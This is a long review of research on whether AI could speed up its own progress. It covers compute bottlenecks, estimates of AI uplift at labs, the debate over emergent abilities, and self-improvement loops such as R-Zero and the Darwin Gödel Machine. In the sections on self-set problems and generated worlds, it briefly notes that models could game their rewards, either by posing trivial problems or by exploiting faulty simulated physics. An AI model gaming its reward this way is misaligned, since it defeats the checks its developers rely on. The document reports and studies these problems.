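If the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, a large increase in AI labour might just produce a long queue of untested ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* put this scenario to AI researchers, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so extra labour would not bring enormous speed-ups.

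Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, it measures how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the following conditions, in terms of r, that AI labour would have to meet for growth to become explosive while the supply of chips stayed the same.

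| How well labour can replace compute | What explosive growth requires |
|---|---|
| Well (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1), with labour and compute equally important | r above 2 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

The middle row is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which research input is compute raised to one power times labour raised to another, with the powers adding up to 1. If both powers are a half, doubling the labour raises research input by only 41%, so r has to be twice as high. If labour's power is a third, which is one estimate of researchers' pay as a share of model-training costs, r has to be above 3. In the bottom row, the number of chips eventually limits research input. Growth could then explode only if ideas got easier to find, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and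 Wu think this fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. The companies used far more compute per employee, which implied a σ of about 2.6 and would make labour a good substitute for compute. But their AI models also grew, so experiments at close to full scale became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of compute, σ came out at about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

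The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the salaries are guesses based on job advertisements and similar sources. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu used a third of each company's training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the conclusions if the true ratio stayed the same for the whole decade, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong.

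The recent growth in compute is also an argument against a very tight compute bottleneck. The world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, so it was about a hundredth as large four years ago, yet extra researchers were surely useful then. Compute has since grown much faster than staff, so if research needed the two in fixed proportions, there should now be plenty of compute to spare for more researchers. But this argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the models, since companies may not be able to run many more full-scale experiments now than they could then.

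Much therefore depends on how small a useful experiment can be. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might extrapolate better from small tests, run each test with less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would change them, because each improvement would in effect add to the supply of experiments.

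Even if a company can run enough experiments, the new algorithms it finds may need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms bring no benefit until the company has enough compute to use them, so progress stops when the supply of chips stops growing. But past algorithms may have suited large scale only because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. If chips were scarce, researchers might look for different methods.

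The supply of chips also isn't fixed. Revenue from better AI pays for more of them, which creates a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the loops add up, so progress could sustain itself even if the software loop were too weak to sustain it alone. This would take longer, and the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for all the chips and power stations.

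Parker Whitfill returned to the dispute in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), written with Anson Ho. They want companies to run tests. A company could randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets and see which makes more difference. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers instead how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

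### How strong the loop is now

Since companies haven't published the results of such tests, current estimates rely on cruder data. Cunningham and colleagues start from their r of 1 and add that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which means each point has to increase it by roughly 15%.

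They then compare this with what Anthropic's engineers have reported. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026 the engineers put their labour uplift at about four, meaning that without AI they would have to work about four times as fast to get the same amount done. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. At that rate the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs, though the economists think that a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate.

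Naam (2026) is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on a model from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues' research group. Two changes to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation give a similar range. If labour counts for a third of research input, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, and the loop is about five times too weak. If the true uplift is also two rather than four, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the loop is about 11 times too weak.

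Six weeks after Naam's essay, Ajeya Cotra of METR reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra's colleagues had just found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Cotra used that doubling to infer how much AI must be speeding up the researchers.

Progress in AI comes from training compute and compute multipliers. If each contributed half of past progress and only the multipliers speed up, they have to arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If multipliers contributed two-thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates the required speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. In a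 Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase about 4 to 9 times.

That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to keep it going. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that the uplift would be about 10 after several months of this, though it could be considerably higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. An uplift of 10 is like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. That is worth more than having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one.

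Both calculations depend on how much labour matters compared with experiments. If labour counts for a third instead of a half, Naam's loop gets weaker, and the uplift needed to explain Anthropic's doubling rises to between 8 and 27 times. If labour can hardly replace experiments, no uplift could explain the doubling. So if AI caused most of the doubling, compute can't yet be as tight a bottleneck as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, unless AI has also been reducing the compute that experiments need.

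Cotra and Naam are also estimating different things. Cotra's figure is the total uplift so far, whereas the strength of the loop depends on how much the next improvement will add. A large uplift that built up over many generations of models is compatible with a weak loop. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, with labour and compute equally important, a rise in uplift from 1 to 10 would meet the condition only if it happened within about 7.5 ECI points, or around six months of progress at the pace of the best public models since late 2024. If the rise took the whole period since early 2025, the loop was too weak on average, even if Cotra's figure is right. The loop could still be strong enough now if most of the rise came in the past few months.

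Cotra expects the gains to compound. If researchers now do a year's work in about a month, better models should soon speed them up further, and the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of the pace does not imply another, and by Cotra's own reasoning, part of each gain in uplift is offset by new ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gains from using AI to optimise algorithms may run out quickly. Outsiders also cannot check the main premise, because METR removed much of its most informative evidence from the public report, and Cotra has not seen the full version.

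Naam's case has weakened somewhat since September. He argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's finding at Anthropic is one. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each gain in ability now adds more to research than earlier gains did, so an average over the past two years probably understates the loop's current strength. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the assessment. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, commented that it rests on a lot of assumptions and called himself agnostic. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith questioned whether this is the right debate for AI safety at all.

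Researchers still lack a measure of how much research effort rises with each gain in AI ability. Studies of uplift usually compare working with AI to working without it, which measures the total gain so far. To measure the effect of each gain, a company would have to randomly assign researchers to an older or a newer model and compare how much each group got done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model one ECI point ahead would have to make research about 15% more productive.

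## Whether abilities of generative models appear suddenly

In these growth models, AI ability rises smoothly with software efficiency. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models instead gain some abilities suddenly.

### The claim and the objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) argues that extending the trend from smaller models, which score near chance, would not have predicted emergent abilities.

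"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Scores for Google's LaMDA stayed close to zero until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored well above that.

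Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers mistakenly suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it, and suggested trying a different kind of model. A later Google model of broadly the same kind, with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance. But Wei and colleagues did not think each ability required a fixed model size, since better training data might produce it in a smaller model.

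They also warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a general objection. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability p^L. For a 20-token answer, this gives:

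| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees scores of almost zero and then a steep rise. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. At 70% accuracy per token, a model gets about one answer in 1,250 completely right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

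Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that includes many of the original examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

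The choice of metric can also create "emergence" where nobody had reported it. A simple network for compressing and reconstructing images improved smoothly as it grew. When researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a chosen cutoff, the network seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

This explains many of the 2022 examples well. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that it explains all of them, and say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over scoring misses what emergence is, namely abilities of a whole network that we cannot reduce to the behaviour of its individual neurons. But an ability could be emergent in this sense and still develop gradually, so we can't infer from this argument how much warning to expect.

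### What scoring does not explain

Partial credit can be misleading too. Suppose a model has to add 10 and 11. If we score it by how far each digit is from the correct one, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score, although 22 is wrong by 1 and 11 is wrong by 10. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that a smooth score may not measure progress towards the ability being tested. A smooth score may not help with forecasting either. Wei and colleagues found that models were assigning more and more probability to the right answers on six BIG-Bench tasks while their test scores were still near chance, but they could not predict from this when the scores would rise.

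Some abilities also have a clear starting point even when tests give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared them by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2.

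Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. This suggests that size matters mainly because it helps a model learn to predict text, and that a smaller model can catch up if it trains on more data. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

Du and colleagues repeated the two exams with smoother measures, and the models still began to do better than guessing at the same loss. One measure was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower scores are better. Giving each option on a four-option question a probability of 25% scores 0.75. The models' Brier scores improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but only to the level of this uniform guess. The models had become less confident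 in wrong answers without getting better at picking the right one.

This is evidence of a real onset but not of a jump, because the scores climbed gradually afterward. Other developers can't just watch for a loss of 2.2, because that figure depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens.

### When identical training gives different results

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could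 add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily see a jump. Suppose a model's chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. One company might get three failures followed by two successes and conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size. Another company using the same method might conclude that it appears at the second.

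Part of the change was sudden. No model succeeded below a certain size, and the first successes appeared as soon as models had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) in each layer. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. Models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's largest error on any one token, so the split did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

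To get closer to real language models, they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most models scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance level or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

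The Qwen experiment shows mainly that learning a format can be all-or-nothing. A model that guesses on MMLU gets 25%, so one that scores near zero has failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. This makes the result weaker evidence about knowledge than it seems. A third experiment is more informative about learning rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a correct rule based on grammar and a wrong one based on word order. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer models followed the correct rule and scored 100%, but some followed the wrong one and scored 0%.

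### Abrupt changes during training

Sudden changes can also occur within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study in which Olsson and co-authors followed 34 transformers during training. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer formed "induction heads" and suddenly became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Induction heads are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next again.

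Such a change need not cause a jump between released models. Du and colleagues trained two of their models on 3 trillion tokens each. If induction heads formed after 5 billion tokens, they would appear within the first 0.2% of training, so any model a company finished training would already have them.

The best-known abrupt change is "grokking", which Power and co-authors discovered in small networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (on a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) recounts that the networks first memorised the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, with further training on the same examples, they suddenly got the new ones right. Later studies found that the internal circuits for the general solution had been forming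 gradually while the test score stayed flat. Someone who could measure those circuits might therefore be able to predict the change.

It is unclear how far findings about grokking apply to large language models. The networks in those studies trained many times on a small set of examples, whereas a language model rarely sees the same text many times. Lubana and colleagues therefore doubt that explanations based on perfect memorisation apply to language models. However, Du and colleagues point out that a language model may fit some patterns in its data, such as addition, long before it fits the rest, so something like grokking could happen in one part of what it learns.

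Hong and Hong looked for a similar change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, which they trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length of its words, the variety of its vocabulary, and how many of its words were real. At one point early in training, the output changed from fragments to coherent words and several of these measures shifted together, but the ordinary loss curve showed no break.

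Hong and Hong think this is a real reorganisation, partly because so many measures agreed. But a word counts as real only if every letter is right, so exact-match scoring could explain some of the effect. The measures also all come from the same text, so their agreement is less impressive. This experiment is weaker evidence than the research on induction heads, in which researchers could connect the change in performance to a particular circuit.

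### Tasks that need several skills at once

The multiplication behind the exact-match effect also applies to skills. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. They trained a model on four of the eight combinations and tested whether it could produce the other four.

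The model learned the combinations in order of how much they differed from its training data. It could draw those that differed in one respect after about 20 passes through the data. It suddenly learned to draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two respects, only at about the 40th pass. Colour caused the delay, as the model had learned shape and size much earlier.

Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If a task needs n independent skills, and a model has probability p of learning each missing skill at each step, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

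(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

For example, let p be 5%. After 20 steps, the model has a 64% chance of having learned any one skill but only a 1% chance of having learned all ten that a task requires. After 50 steps the figures are 92% and 45%, and after 80 steps they are 98% and 85%. The task therefore seems to go from almost impossible to likely, even though the chance of having learned each skill rises more and more slowly. Once a task requires many skills, doubling their number delays this change by only about 14 steps.

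Schaeffer and colleagues would attribute the sharpness to the choice to multiply, which is right in a sense, but the task may require multiplying. Someone who asks for a small blue triangle does not want a red one, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Both the gradual improvement in the skills and the sudden improvement in what people can use are real, as with the fixed bars described earlier.

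Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning in photographs of faces, where the model had to combine gender, hair colour and smiling, but the model learned one new combination before some of the combinations in its training data. The researchers attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the photographs.

Lubana and colleagues propose a different source of sharp onsets, based on percolation, the theory of how scattered links join up into a network. Suppose a model's training text says that men walk, that men are stoic, and that lawyers walk. Each statement links a thing to a property. The shared property suggests that lawyers and men are the same kind of thing, so lawyers may be stoic too. With few links, the model can draw few such conclusions. Once there are enough, most of the small clusters of links merge into one large one, and the model can suddenly infer many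 combinations it has never seen. The number of links needed is about the square root of the number of possible pairs. With 100 things and 10,000 properties, there are a million possible pairs, so the large cluster begins to form after about 1,000 random links.

To test this, they invented a language with 900 things and 18,000 properties and trained a small transformer on it. The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. After about 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belonged together, and soon improved at the narrower tasks of unscrambling sentences and writing sentences with given words. Much later, it began to infer which descriptions fitted which things. It got 30 to 35% of these matches right, whereas memorising pairs would have yielded at most 20%.

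The theory predicts that with four times as many properties, the model should take twice as many steps to reach that last stage, when it learns the underlying structure. This is roughly what happened. But the ability to unscramble descriptive sentences, which depends on the same knowledge, took about eight times as many steps to appear. When the language had twice as many things in it, the same increase in properties delayed unscrambling about sixteenfold. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these longer delays.

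### From small models to frontier ones

The evidence is weaker for larger models. Researchers can train a toy model hundreds of times and know exactly what there is to learn. But a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, learns from an enormous mixture of data in a training run that few can afford to repeat. Okawa and colleagues compare their experiments to research on mice, which can suggest a mechanism but cannot show that it works the same way in people.

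The arithmetic of combined skills should carry over best because it depends on the task, not the network. But today's agents can often run a test, notice a mistake and fix it, so one error need not ruin the result, and abilities may appear less suddenly than the formula suggests. Induction heads and the loss thresholds were found in real language models, though the largest that Du and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters. They also caution that even larger models may not have further thresholds.

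We don't know whether chance matters for frontier models, because companies do not publish dozens of full-scale runs that differ only in their seeds. In the addition experiment, success became more common as models grew, so large models may acquire basic skills reliably. But a frontier model may be just large enough for some harder skill, and then a second run with a different seed might turn out differently. None of these experiments covered reasoning models, which are improving faster.

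Predicting when an ability will appear is still difficult. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters need to estimate both the chance that a run will acquire an ability and how well a successful run will perform. They also discuss a 2024 study in which Snell and co-authors gave models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared in smaller models. Developers could use this as an early warning, since a larger model may learn without extra training what a small one learns with a little. Lubana and colleagues recommend finding the structure that several tasks depend on and testing for it directly. All of these methods require choosing which ability to look for, so they offer little protection against abilities that nobody has thought of.

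### Sudden skills and smooth averages

Individual abilities can appear abruptly. Many of the famous examples from 2022 probably improved gradually and only looked sudden because the scoring was strict, but induction heads, grokking and the split between random seeds are harder to explain this way. Whether an ability also jumps between two released models depends partly on how much they differ in training compute. If a company uses ten times as much compute for its next model, even a fairly gradual improvement may look like a jump to its customers.

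Many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve. If a series of models acquired 1,000 skills over 100 months, each all at once in a random month, about ten would arrive each month, usually between 5 and 15, and the total would rise with no visible break. Lubana and colleagues saw something similar, with sharp drops in the loss on separate tasks looking gentler in the total loss. Steady progress on a broad index is therefore no evidence that the individual skills arrived gradually.

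The averaging works only if a model learns the skills independently of one another. If hundreds of them depend on one structure, they may all improve soon after the model learns it, and the total would then jump too. For this reason, Lubana and colleagues include simultaneous improvement on several tasks in their definition of emergence.

An average can also be misleading. If one weak skill, such as research taste, is holding back AI research as colour held back the blue triangle, a sudden gain in that skill could transform research without a visible bend in the index.

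## How far systems improve by learning on their own

A model might gain a missing skill, such as research taste, by practising it without human teachers. If practice also made the model better at practising, each round could improve it more than the last. Researchers have built many loops of this kind, and we can track the scores over successive rounds for several of them.

### Self-play in games

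During self-play, AlphaZero searches ahead from each position to find better moves than its neural network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to predict both those moves and the winner, which the rules of the game determine, and the stronger network plays the next batch of games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, began with random moves and eventually won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

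Go suits this kind of learning unusually well because a program can use the rules to score any finished game correctly with almost no computation. But the system could not speed up its own learning. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026), people designed the learning algorithm, and it stayed fixed throughout. Getting better at Go did not make the network any better at designing learning algorithms.

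### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For language models, the nearest equivalent to the rules of Go is a problem with a known answer. The model writes several solutions, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues trained a model this way on 2,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions to each. Its success rate on a single attempt at these problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

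Such gains can reverse even when the check is reliable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a study of models that learned to write code against an automatic test. Within a single run, the success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour did not prevent the collapse.

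### Whether the training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

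In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a model initially solves each of 80 problems in 5% of attempts and never solves the other 20. After training, it solves each of 60 problems in 70% of attempts and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 50 | 74% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on one attempt, but it can no longer solve 20 of the problems at all. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Given 128 attempts at each problem in a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In the 2,000-problem experiment, pass@256 fell as single-attempt success rose.

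Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one mathematics benchmark, and 24 of the problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Programs also rarely pass a full set of tests by chance. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

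Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). After prolonged training on a wide range of tasks, their model solved some problems it had previously failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, so both findings may be right.

A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from three families. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, as in distillation, so the experiment does not show that a model can get past its limits on its own.

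Reliability matters a great deal to most users, because a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. But a self-improving loop also needs new abilities. If training only strengthens existing abilities, the gains stop once they are all reliable. Yue and colleagues tested models only up to 32 billion parameters, so their experiments can't settle whether this happens in frontier models.

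### Models that set their own problems

People still have to supply the problems for this kind of training. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to write the problems as well as solve them. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program, in each case from the other two. The computer checks the answer by running code, and training improves the model at both writing and solving problems.

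A setter could earn easy rewards by posing trivial problems, so the reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. A problem the solver always or never gets right earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved half the time earns 0.5.

The method worked better with stronger models, raising average scores on mathematics and coding tests by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. It also scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier methods that used tens of thousands of human-written examples. It needed no human-written problems, but it did need a computer to work out the right answers.

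R-Zero removes the outside check too. It starts with two copies of one model, a questioner and a solver, and each round has four steps:

1. The questioner writes mathematics problems, and the solver attempts each one several times.
2. Training rewards the questioner most for problems on which half of the solver's answers agree, with a penalty for repeating similar wording.
3. The improved questioner writes a new set. The system keeps the problems on which the solver is neither too consistent nor too inconsistent, and treats the most common answer as correct.
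4. The solver trains on those answers, and the next round begins.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

They traced the decline partly to bad questions. About 77% of the questions were valid in the first round, but only 40% were by the fifth. The rest were ambiguous, contradictory or missing a condition. The filter reduced the valid share further, to 28% of the fifth round's training data, probably because questions with no right answer tend to produce disagreement, which the filter uses as a sign of suitable difficulty. To test whether bad questions did harm, the researchers trained one model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and a second on a matched set in which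 another model had repaired the invalid ones. The second model's final score was 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the first.

The questioner's problems also became less varied. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. The penalty for repetition compared only wording, so it didn't penalize the same problem in different words. By round ten, even among valid questions, the solver's most common answer was right only 2% of the time, so almost everything it was learning was wrong.

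Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, which first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any of them poses the same underlying problem. R-Quest scored 51.9 in round ten and beat R-Zero's best score in every round. Performance eventually collapsed without the validity check and declined more gradually without the repetition check.

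R-Quest prevented the collapse, but its gains did not accelerate. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6, and five more rounds added only 0.3 points. It also depended on a stronger outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which had labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise bad questions. The solver kept training on some of these examples in every round.

The models that *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains to answer questions by searching for information peaked within about 50 training steps, and further rounds brought little or no improvement. The loop in *MM-Zero* (2026), which generates its own images to reason about, was still improving when the experiment ended. One model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy reached 56.6% after five. R-Zero was also improving after three rounds, so five may be too few to tell whether the gains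 will continue.

### Practice worlds and generated data

Loops like these could provide training material when human text runs short. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes agents that practise using computers on tasks built from their own failures. It also describes Agent0, in which one agent sets tasks and another learns to solve them with tools. Simulators can also provide practice. In one of the *Hyperagents* experiments, an agent wrote reward functions, which are the scoring rules for reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot then learned to move by trial and error under those rules.

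The value of a generated world, however, depends on how well results in it can be checked. In a programming exercise, running the code shows whether the answer works. Chen and colleagues note that robotics has no equally easy test, and a robot that practises in a world with faulty physics may learn to exploit the faults. Some systems therefore tie practice to outside material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes two of them. SPICE writes questions about passages from real documents, and R-Few adds a small pool of human-labelled examples.

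A model can also train on its own solutions to existing problems. In STaR, a method from 2022, the model writes out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, trains on them and repeats the process. Checking against known answers filters out many mistakes, but not flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Without such a filter, a model that learns from its own output can degrade, which researchers call model collapse. In a study in *Nature*, Shumailov and co-authors found that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a collection of human writing use a certain construction. A model learns from 100 sentences drawn at random from the collection, and uses the construction as often as they do. A second model learns from 100 sentences written by the first, and so on. There is a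 37% chance that the first 100 sentences don't contain the construction, in which case no later model can recover it. If the process goes on long enough, the chance that the construction disappears is 99%.

Now suppose people write ten of the 100 sentences for each new model. The construction may still vanish for a while, but it will keep coming back. Chen and colleagues describe a theory in which mixing in real data prevents collapse for a similar reason. They conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to be purely closed. Nobody has established the minimum amount of real data needed.

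Real data can include the results of running a program as well as human writing, because those results also bring in information from outside. In one study in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times. Without outside information, each revision tended to change less than the last and mostly reworded what was there. Verifying the work once, in the third round, was enough to make the revisions change more again.

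Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest among checks, followed by tests that run code, AI judges and, at the bottom, a model's confidence in its own answer. The strongest improvements have generally come from loops with checks near the top, though the survey presents this as a pattern and did not measure it. A model's confidence is an especially poor guide because training on it reinforces the mistakes the model is most sure about. The kind of check also affects which subjects researchers study. More than two-thirds of the self-improvement systems surveyed in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) use a target that a machine can check.

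### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also improve by rewriting its harness, the code that calls its underlying model and runs its tools, while the model stays the same. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

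The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Keeping weaker agents can help, since the best agent on SWE-bench descended from two that had scored lower than their parents.

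The changes were practical. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and replace individual passages instead of whole files. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, 80 rounds took about two weeks and raised the agent's score from 20% to 50%.

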